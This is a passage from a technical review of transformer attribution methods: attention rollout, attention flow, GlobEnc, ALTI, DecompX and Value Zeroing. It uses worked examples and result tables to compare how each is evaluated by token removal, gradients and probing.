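Both methods start by averaging each layer's attention maps over its heads, which gives one matrix W per layer. They then add the residual connection. If attention did nothing but average vectors, a layer would turn its incoming vectors V into V + WV, or (I + W)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Each row of I + W sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

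A = 0.5W + 0.5I

This amounts to assuming that every token, in every layer, gets half of its new vector from its old one and half from attention.

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The entry in row i and column j of the rollout matrix estimates how much of input token j has reached position i after L layers. It equals the probability that a random walk starting at position i in the top layer and moving down ends at token j. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability 0.5, and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. Each row therefore still sums to 1.

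Attention flow treats the same entries as pipe capacities. For each input token, it computes the most that could flow between that token and position i if no pipe exceeds its capacity and every position in between passes on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout would multiply the weights along it. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their amounts can't simply be added, and finding the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm. The method calculates each input token's flow separately, so the results need not sum to 1.

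Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give running times of order d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, these come to about 200,000 and 39 billion. The rollout figure is for a single position, and the full table takes about n times as long with ordinary matrix multiplication. In *ATMAN*, a paper on explaining large generative models, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) dismiss flow as unfeasible to compute.

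To study one head, an analyst can use that head's own map in its layer and the averaged maps in all the layers below. Tracing the same head number through every layer would be a mistake, because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing the result to the next layer.

### "Bark" after two layers

In the three-token example, adding the residual connection changes the "bark" row of layer 2 from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), in the order "dogs", "bark", [SEP]. The rows of layer 1 become (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) for "dogs", (0.15, 0.55, 0.30) for "bark" and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) for [SEP]. Rollout weights the three layer 1 rows by the layer 2 row:

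0.1 × (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) + 0.6 × (0.15, 0.55, 0.30) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) = (0.165, 0.355, 0.480)

Attention flow replaces each product with the smaller of its two numbers. The three paths to "dogs" then carry 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.30. We can add these because, with only two layers, the paths to a given token share no pipes.

| Method | "dogs" | "bark" | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
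| Average of the two raw maps | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.600 |
| Product of the raw maps, no residual | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.720 |
| Rollout | 0.165 | 0.355 | 0.480 |
| Flow | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flow, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rollout on norm-weighted maps | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Rollout still ranks [SEP] first because it corrects for mixing and the residual connection but starts from raw weights, which ignore how short the transformed vector of [SEP] is. Flow does not distinguish "bark" from [SEP]. The last row comes from multiplying each weight by the norm of its transformed vector, rescaling each row of the attention matrix to sum to 1, and then adding the residual connection. This lowers [SEP] to 0.11 and moves "dogs" from last place almost to first.

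### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a task where the right answer depends on a known word. Given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", a model has to predict whether the verb that follows is singular or plural. The verb must agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small transformer on this task, with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. Its tokens could attend in both directions, and it predicted correctly 96% of the time.

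They compared the [CLS] row of each map with blank-out scores for 2,000 test sentences. A token's blank-out score is the drop in the probability of the correct answer when an unknown-word token takes its place. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
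| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, which feeds the classifier, both methods do much better than raw weights. When the comparison is with gradients instead of blank-out scores, the figures for that layer are 0.46 for raw weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable than rollout, although on blank-out scores its only advantage is reaching 0.70 at an earlier layer.

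In the first row of the table, raw weights from layer 1 agree with the blank-out scores about as well as rollout does after all six layers. This makes some sense, since layer 1 is the only layer whose columns still stand for words not yet mixed with their context. Rollout in layer 1 differs from the raw map only by the added residual connection, which doesn't change the order of the tokens other than [CLS] in the [CLS] row. So the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from moving [CLS] up the ranking, which has a large effect in short sentences.

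The result didn't carry over to a pretrained model. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These are averages over 100 samples with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

In individual examples, flow tends to spread its weight evenly over the most-attended tokens, while rollout picks out fewer. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands in for a name, both methods give high weight to the subject "article" and to the distracting noun "systems", though only changing the subject was reported to flip the model's answer. When BERT predicted the missing pronoun in "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow was consistent with the model's preference between "his" and "her".

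### What the assumed half does over many layers

An error in the residual share compounds because rollout applies the share once per layer. The simplest path through the network stays at a token's own position in every layer. With a share of 0.5 per layer, that path keeps 0.5¹², or 0.02%, of the token after 12 layers. With BERT-base's measured share of about 0.81 for a token's own position, it keeps about 8%, more than 300 times as much. In the random walk, ordinary rollout makes an average of six jumps between the top of BERT-base and the input, while the measured share would give an average of 2.3.

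We can make the same change in the three-token example by using the norm-weighted maps and scaling the contributions of other tokens to a total of 0.19 in each layer. The result is 0.68 for "bark", 0.25 for "dogs" and 0.07 for [SEP]. "Dogs" is still the most important other word, but "bark" now depends mostly on itself.

The 8% is only a rough figure, because shares of norms ignore direction and so are not true proportions. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use a formula for attention's share that allows for this:

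λ = (‖output‖ + ‖attention‖ − ‖input‖) / (2‖output‖)

Here "input" is what enters the layer through the residual connection, "attention" is what the heads add, and "output" is their sum. Each norm is taken over all the tokens of a text at once. The formula measures attention's contribution as the average of its own norm and the increase in norm when it is added to the input. The table applies the formula to an input of norm 3 and an attention term of norm 1.

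| Direction of the attention output | Norm of the sum | Attention's share of the norms | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the input | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Perpendicular | 3.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Opposite | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last line, the heads have cut the vector's length by a third, but a rollout with λ = 0 would treat the layer as if they had done nothing, because a single non-negative number can't describe both mixing and erasing. Csordás and colleagues found that attention's output tends to point against the residual vector in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, so this case isn't unusual.

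### GlobEnc and its ablation

In GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues measured the residual connection's share instead of assuming it was half. For each layer of BERT, they split the output into one vector per input token, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for the attention block, and continued the split through the second residual connection and the second normalisation. They left out the feed-forward network's output, although it still affects the standard deviation used in the second normalisation. The norms of these vectors form the layer's map. GlobEnc then multiplies the maps as rollout does, but without adding an identity matrix, because the maps already include the residual connection.

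The GlobEnc paper builds up its method one component at a time on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the rank correlation between the final [CLS] row and gradient saliency, computed here as the gradient multiplied by the input.

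| Map used in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Raw weights, fixed half (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Raw weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, measured residual, first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
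| Norms, measured residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Ordinary rollout ranks the words of a film review slightly worse than chance by this measure, which is disputed. Using vector norms instead of raw weights improves the ranking a lot, and so does measuring the residual share instead of fixing it at one half, whichever change comes first. With the share still fixed at one half, norms reach only 0.48 on SST-2.

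The drop to −0.21 is the oddest result, since adding a real component of the layer made the map much worse. Modarressi and colleagues found a few extreme entries in the learned scales of each of the two normalisations, with the two sets working in opposite directions. They suspect that the second normalisation partly cancels the effect of the first on those entries. A map that includes the first normalisation but not the second would then give a few entries far too much weight in the norm. The maps from the 2021 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues do exactly this, so they are a poor choice for multiplying across layers. They also matched gradient-based maps noticeably less well within single layers.

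Multiplying the maps from all twelve layers also helps, scoring 0.77 on SST-2 against 0.41 for the last layer's map alone. The product already scores 0.74 by layer 6, and Modarressi and colleagues conclude that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and changes their order only slightly afterwards.

### Carrying vectors instead of norms

ALTI, the distance-based method of Ferrando and colleagues, combines layers in the same way. Its tables already include the residual connection, so it multiplies them directly. If a contribution is cut to zero in one layer, the multiplication removes every path through that entry, even if many small contributions along those paths might have added up.

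GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each vector to a single non-negative number before moving on to the next layer, which loses any cancellation between layers. Suppose layer 1 adds (1, 0) from "dogs" to one position and (−1, 0) from "dogs" to another. If layer 2 then adds these two positions in equal amounts, nothing from "dogs" is left. A product of tables would still give "dogs" a positive share, because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers.

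In 2023 Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this with DecompX, which keeps the vectors throughout and never takes their norms. At every position, it stores one vector for each input token and passes all of them through the next layer, where the parts that came from "dogs" can reinforce or cancel each other. It includes the feed-forward network by scaling each part by the same factor that the activation function applied to the whole. Finally, it sends the parts through the classifier, which gives every token a positive or negative score for each class.

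Storing the vectors takes far more memory than storing only their norms. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, a table of norms has 16,384 entries per layer, while the vectors have 12.6 million. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed. None of these methods captures the influence of a token that changes where a head attends but contributes little itself.

### The pull toward early tokens in decoders

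Abnar and Zuidema developed both methods for models whose tokens attend in both directions, and warned that both would be biased toward the start of the text in a decoder. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so a random walk along the attention weights never leaves that token once it gets there. From any other token, the walk can move to an earlier one, and each additional layer gives it another chance to do so.

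*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which every token attends equally to itself and everything before it and there is no residual connection. For the last position of a long text, the density of influence at relative position x (0 for the start, 1 for the end) after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this density is 1 everywhere. Integrating it over the first tenth of the text gives 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 80% after four and 97% after six. The calculation uses no information about the words.

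*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proved that the pull toward the first token strengthens with depth in a model consisting only of attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues extended the analysis to models with a residual connection. Under conditions that keep every attention weight above some minimum, all the weight ends up on the first token if the sum of the layers' attention shares λ grows to infinity as layers are added, but not if the sum stays finite. Ordinary rollout sets λ to one half in every layer, so the sum grows to infinity and rollout on a deep enough decoder will rank the first token highest whatever the input.

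Real decoders are deep enough for this to show. Herasimchyk and colleagues took ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers and used gradients to measure how strongly each position influences the next-token prediction on average. Most influence came from the beginning and the end of the text. They compared this profile with rollout's by calculating the average distance weight has to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance was 0.62 with no residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with λ measured in each layer, so the fixed half was barely better than ignoring the residual connection. The ranking stayed the same when they used blank-out scores instead of gradients, with distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10.

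On longer texts the half sometimes did much better. The table shows distances for four of the models on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Layers | Half, 256 tokens | Measured, 256 tokens | Half, 2,048 tokens | Measured, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 36 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MPT 30B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

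BLOOM, Falcon and MPT lower a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, so a walk probably needs more layers to get back to the start of a long text than the two shallower models have. If so, the weight of one half worked well there partly by luck.

These experiments test the influence of positions and provide little evidence about individual words. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged the profiles over 1,000 texts, and for BLOOM, Falcon and MPT they removed content from the attention scores, leaving only the effect of distance. But all three versions of rollout used the same maps, so the improvement comes from the residual share. In another test on six models, they scaled attention's output up or down, and rollout correctly predicted whether the early and late positions would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons.

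Attention flow is also biased toward early tokens in a decoder. With ten tokens and equal capacities, the first token has ten outgoing edges and the last has one, so the first gets ten times the flow. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) divide each token's flow by a factor based on its position, chosen so that equal capacities would give equal scores. Abnar and Zuidema had likewise suggested normalising by the number of tokens each position can attend to.

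### Rows that become alike

Rollout loses information as layers are added, even in models without a mask, which have no absorbing first token. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures how much the rows of a rollout table differ by taking half the largest total difference between any two rows. The measure is 1 when two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 when all rows are identical. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.60 after one layer to 0.42 after two.

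In one experiment, transformers of 3 to 20 layers were trained to predict people's age from 72 medical measurements, each with its own token. The measured difference in rollout between positions fell from 0.17 at 3 layers to 0.00076 at 11 and 0.0000015 at 20. In the deepest model, rollout therefore gives practically the same ranking of the inputs for every position and can't show what a particular position depends on. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the models themselves showed no comparable collapse.

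Most of this decline seems to come from rollout's assumption that the residual connection contributes half of each layer's output. If attention were perfectly uniform, the rows would differ only through the residual connection, and the measure would be exactly 0.5 to the power of the number of layers. That gives 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20, close to what Biccari and colleagues found. With an own share of 0.81 per layer, the measure would be about 0.015 at 20 layers. Near-identical rows in a rollout table computed over many layers are therefore weak evidence that the model's vectors have become alike.

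The common ranking did reflect some training, since it was about eight times further from uniform in trained models than in randomly initialised ones. It shared two to five of its top six measurements with a gradient-based method, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated across all 72 measurements. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model, not to explain its predictions.

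### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. A player's value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, over every order in which the players could join. It is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. Computing it for the tokens of a text is usually impractical because there are so many orders.

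In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) offered a proof that attention flow gives Shapley values with little computation. Their players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network. Blocking a token then removes its flow without changing the flow through the others, so the token adds the same amount to the payoff whatever order the tokens join the group in. That amount is its Shapley value.

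The payoff in the proof is the amount of flow, so a token's share of it doesn't measure whether the token helped the model get the answer right, which is what most readers care about. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge this limit, though they suggest that total flow reflects the model's confidence.

Metzger and colleagues object to the step in which blocking one token leaves the others unaffected. Suppose a position gives each of two tokens a weight of 0.5 and itself receives only 0.5 from above. Either token alone could send 0.5 through it, but together they can still send only 0.5. If the flow is recomputed for each group, what one token adds depends on whether the other is present, and a fair division would give each 0.25. A single run of the algorithm may give one token 0.5 and the other nothing. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for each token and define a group's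 payoff as the sum, which makes the flows Shapley values by definition, a result they call trivial.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found another gap in attention flow, since a network can have many maximum flows. This happens in the "bark" example if all three input tokens share one calculation. The total flow out of "bark" is at most 1, and every solution that reaches 1 is a maximum flow. Of that total, "dogs" can receive from 0 to 0.30, "bark" from 0.15 to 0.70 and [SEP] from 0.20 to 0.70. Rollout's (0.165, 0.355, 0.480) is one of these solutions. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set up the same problem in two equivalent ways, they got different scores for every sentence they tried.

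Their remedy adds a penalty that grows without limit as any pipe gets close to empty or full. Only one flow minimises the total, so the scores are unique. They then prove that these scores are Shapley values, but the proof again fixes the flow once and adds up the members' shares. Any set of scores would pass that test, because when a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, each member's Shapley value is its own score. This includes rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that rollout values can't be Shapley values.

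### One ranking for every class

Rollout and flow use only attention maps, which are the same whichever output an analyst wants to explain. For a review that calls a film "slow but moving", they give the same ranking of the words for "positive" as for "negative". Deiseroth and colleagues say this is why rollout tends to highlight irrelevant tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the broader claim that attention-based methods show how a model routes information internally but don't measure a token's influence on the final prediction.

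Gradients can connect attention flow to the model's output. The best version of Generalized Attention Flow sets each capacity to the attention weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, drops negative results and averages over the heads. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens in five text classification datasets and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. On long film reviews, the fall was 0.329 for raw weights, 0.354 for rollout, 0.313 for flow based on weights alone and 0.498 for flow with gradients. On the other four datasets, rollout did worse than raw weights and flow based on weights alone did somewhat better. The gradient version beat all three methods on all five datasets. Their capacities, as defined, leave out the residual connection, so the flow in this comparison differs slightly from the original.

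Rollout gives the same map for every class, which probably does less harm when an input contains evidence for only one. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used rollout on a small vision transformer that classifies silicon wafer maps by defect pattern. They blacked out the highlighted areas first and tracked the model's confidence. A lower average means that the method found the areas that mattered. Rollout scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks. The order reversed when they blurred the areas instead of blacking them out. RISE, which only hides random parts of the image and records the output, scored about 0.1 on all four networks.

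## Testing the scores by removing tokens

The corrected maps often differ for the same text. In the "bark" example, rollout ranked "dogs" last with raw weights and almost first with norms. There is no independent record of what each token contributed, so an analyst has to judge the maps against some other measure of importance. Researchers have mostly used four such measures, and the choice between them can determine which method scores best.

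### Four yardsticks

The most direct way to test the scores is to blank out one token and measure how much the correct answer's probability falls. This drop, called the blank-out score, reflects a real effect on the output, but the altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Blanking one token at a time also misses the importance of words that duplicate each other, because the model can still use the duplicate.

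Gradient saliency doesn't alter the text and needs only one extra pass through the model, but it is itself an estimate of importance. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, in which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced Value Zeroing, cites studies where different versions of gradient saliency disagree considerably. A new map that was more accurate than gradient saliency would also score lower for differing from it.

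Analysts can also use sentences in which a single cue word determines the answer, and check whether the map gives that word a high score. But this test requires them to assume how information moves through the model. For example, a model could copy the fact that "pictures" is plural into a neighbouring position in an early layer and read it from there later. An accurate map of the later layer would then give "pictures" a low score.

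The last test is a probing classifier, a small model that tries to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from the hidden vectors of each layer. If it succeeds, that layer's vectors contain the information. But a probe can't show which token the information came from or whether the model uses it.

### How Value Zeroing works

Value Zeroing removes a token inside one layer instead of removing it from the text. To measure how much token i depends on token j in a given layer, the analyst does the following:

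1. Run the model normally and save the layer's output for token i, written x̃ᵢ.
2. Run the layer again on the same incoming vectors, but set token j's value vector to zero in every head. Leave all the queries and keys as they were.
3. Continue through the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network. This gives a second output for token i, x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ.
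4. Calculate the cosine distance between the two outputs, Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ, x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ).

Repeating this for every j and scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives one row of a map. Rollout can then combine the maps from different layers, as it does with other maps.

Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so they stay the same in the second run. If the analyst deleted the token's whole incoming vector, its key would change too, and the softmax would redistribute the weights. In the "bark" row of the three-token example, removing [SEP] entirely raises the weight on "dogs" from 0.30 to 0.75. The measured change would then mostly reflect the extra weight on the other tokens. Setting the value of [SEP] to zero removes only the vector of length 0.12 that it added.

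For a single head, this is nearly the same as norm-based analysis, because removing one weighted vector moves the head's output by exactly the attention weight times the vector's norm. Value Zeroing also includes the rest of the layer, and it runs the feed-forward network unchanged, so it doesn't need a rule for dividing the activation function's output among tokens. It measures the change by cosine distance, which for small changes grows with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the output twice as far gets about four times the score. This exaggerates the differences between tokens, although Mohebbi and colleagues found the same pattern in their results with Euclidean distance.

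ATMAN, by Deiseroth and colleagues, changes the attention scores instead of the values. It scales down one token's scores before the softmax, in every head and layer, and measures how much worse the model then predicts the target text. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that changing the values would shift the model away from the inputs it saw in training. Because lowering one token's scores moves attention to other tokens, ATMAN's measurement includes the effect of that shift, which Value Zeroing deliberately leaves out.

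### Results on agreement sentences

Mohebbi and colleagues tested their method on BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They took 4,276 examples of grammatical agreement and used half for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", for example, BERT must choose between "these" and "this", and only "museums" determines the answer. Fine-tuning raised BERT-base's accuracy from 96% to 99%.

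The table shows rank correlations for both versions of the model. For probing, the researchers compared the share of each layer's score that went to the cue word with how well a probe could read singular or plural from that layer's [MASK] vector. For blank-out, they combined the layers with rollout and compared the scores of the tokens in each sentence.

| Method | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
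|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, residual | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

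Value Zeroing ranks first in every column, but the probing result is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT-base has 12 layers, so each correlation rests on about a dozen points, and the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be chance. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because a probe measures all the information accumulated in the vector so far, while a map describes what one layer adds. The probe's score rises steadily with depth on this task, so a method can do well simply by giving the cue more weight in later layers.

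This also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that gradients are unreliable for single layers. They drew it from three gradient-based methods whose correlations with the probing scores were between −0.86 and −0.97 on the pre-trained model. But once the [MASK] position contains the plural information, changing the representation at the cue's position should affect the prediction less. A gradient that measures how much the prediction still depends on the cue's position should therefore fall as the probe's score rises.

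The blank-out correlations are low even for the best method, possibly because of the task itself. If only the cue matters, the other tokens have blank-out scores near zero, and their order is mostly noise. A map that always ranked the cue first and ordered the rest at random would have an expected rank correlation of 3/(n + 1) for n tokens. "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" has 11 tokens, counting the full stop and the delimiters, which gives 0.25. So the 0.26 for Value Zeroing may be close to the practical limit. By the same rough estimate, the 0.19 for norms means the cue usually ranks about second, and the −0.01 for GlobEnc means it usually ranks near the middle.

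### The conflict over GlobEnc

GlobEnc's near-zero result is surprising because Modarressi and colleagues had reported rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between GlobEnc and gradient saliency. But the two studies differ in several ways. Modarressi and colleagues used BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment, entailment and hate speech, and read the scores from the [CLS] position. Mohebbi and colleagues used agreement sentences, read the scores from the [MASK] position, and compared them with blank-out scores instead of gradient saliency.

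Ferrando and colleagues tested some of these differences using BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment and for subject–verb agreement. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, with a larger fall indicating a better ranking.

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.251 |
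| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.279 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc does about 90% as well as gradient × input on both tasks, and more than twice as well as rollout. Agreement alone therefore can't explain its failure on BLiMP. The [MASK] position can't either, because Ferrando and colleagues also read their agreement scores from there. The remaining possible explanations are the sentences (theirs came from Wikipedia), the fine-tuning and the scoring method. Removing the top tokens tests only whether a map finds the important words, while a rank correlation also depends on the order of the unimportant ones.

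Masking tokens instead of removing them shows the same pattern. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) replaced the highest-ranked tokens with [MASK] and measured the average fall in probability. On SST-2, the fall was 0.307 for GlobEnc, 0.310 for gradient × input and 0.627 for DecompX, their newer method.

GlobEnc resembles gradient saliency and predicts the effect of removing tokens almost as well as gradients do. Other methods can do better than gradients, since ALTI and DecompX both clearly beat gradient × input on sentiment.

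Value Zeroing, by contrast, did best on BLiMP, but Modarressi and colleagues found that it performed poorly on sentiment and entailment with RoBERTa when they scored whole predictions. They say differences in set-up may have contributed, since Mohebbi and colleagues had used a fill-in-the-blank format, but they mainly blame the blank-out measure, which they consider too simple to have revealed the weakness.

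GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX each did best in tests that their own developers ran. Finding out which is best would require running all four on the same models and using every measure on every task. Researchers should read every map at the same position and leave out that position's own entry, because the residual connection inflates it in some maps but not in others. They should also report the scores of a random map and the best possible map, because a correlation of 0.26 means little without them. They should remove tokens in groups as well as individually.

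### What removal can miss

Removing tokens in groups matters because words often duplicate each other. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing". Suppose a model rates this as positive with a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.93 if either adjective is removed and to 0.50 if both are. Each adjective has a blank-out score of 0.02, although the two together account for 0.45. An accurate map that ranked both words highly would therefore match the blank-out scores poorly.

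One remedy is to average a word's effect with the other word present and its effect with the other word missing. Each adjective then gets (0.02 + 0.43)/2, or 0.225, and the two scores add up to 0.45. But the number of possible groups doubles with each extra token, so in practice analysts can only sample them. Deiseroth and colleagues instead suppress a token together with others that have similar embeddings. They developed this method mainly for images, where one object covers many tokens. The method would miss words that support the same answer but have dissimilar embeddings.

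*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied Value Zeroing to biographies with two to six words that reveal the person's gender. BERT relied mostly on the first of these words to predict a later pronoun, and GPT-2 relied mostly on the last. The paper checked this with value patching, which swaps a token's value vector for the one it has in a copy of the text with all the genders reversed, and measures how far the probability of the correct pronoun falls. This avoids the zero vector, which may never otherwise occur in a model. Value Zeroing, value patching and norm-based analysis agreed, whereas raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern. However, Value Zeroing and value patching both change one token at a time, so both could miss the effect of duplicated cues.

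Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for every removal test. The DecompX tests used [MASK] because it appears in BERT's training data, but only about 12% of tokens were masks there, while the tests masked up to 90% of a sentence. Even so, when BERT was given only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy on SST-2 fell by only 2.64% from 92.89%. A fine-tuned model can still classify text with many gaps accurately if the right words remain.

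GPT-style models have no such familiar placeholder. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests several methods on six language models. It warns that results depend on whether the analyst masks or replaces tokens, and that scores are comparable only when the tokens are changed in the same way.

### Tests on decoder models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a further problem in a popular "soft" test. The test randomly sets tokens' input vectors to zero, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores, so methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores therefore beat every established method when the test measured how well the kept words preserved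 the prediction. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same expected share of words.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over datasets. In the deletion test, a higher number means that removing top-ranked tokens changed the answer more often. In the insertion test, a lower number means that adding top-ranked tokens restored it sooner. The last two columns use the corrected soft test, and higher is better in both.

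| Method | Deletion, 8B | Insertion, 8B | Soft removal, 70B | Soft retention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.377 | 0.510 |

Value Zeroing leads these methods in one column and is level with random scores in another. Among them, raw attention does best in both 70B columns, which is unexpected after its poor results on BERT. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, narrowly beats raw attention on soft removal (0.420) but not on soft retention.

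These tests let the model recompute its attention weights after each change, which may partly explain the results. When Huang and Chan held the weights fixed on the two smaller models, as Value Zeroing does within a layer, several methods consistently outperformed raw attention. They conclude that a model attends to some words that have little effect on its output. Value Zeroing is also slow at this scale, taking about 45 seconds per review compared with 0.3 for raw attention.

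Other recent comparisons also found mixed results for the established methods. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that integrated gradients and attention-based scores often do badly on soft retention, though differences in how much text was kept may have affected the results. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) removed tokens and found that their new gradient-based scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

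Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removal tests to train a scoring method. They blocked random halves of the context, recorded how the probability of the model's response changed, and learned one coefficient per attention head to predict these changes. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response needs only its attention weights.

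They tested the scores by removing parts of the context, adding up the scores of the parts that remained, and comparing the totals with the actual probabilities. The sum captures only part of the effect of duplicated words. The learned scores beat both gradients and plain averages of attention on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and roughly matched methods that run many removals for every example. Plain averages did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The attention weights evidently contain enough information to predict the effects of removal, but averaging over the heads loses much of it.

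Neither Huang and Chan nor Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested norm-based maps, GlobEnc or ALTI, so their results don't show whether those corrections help on large decoders.

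## What the corrections changed for heads that attend to delimiters

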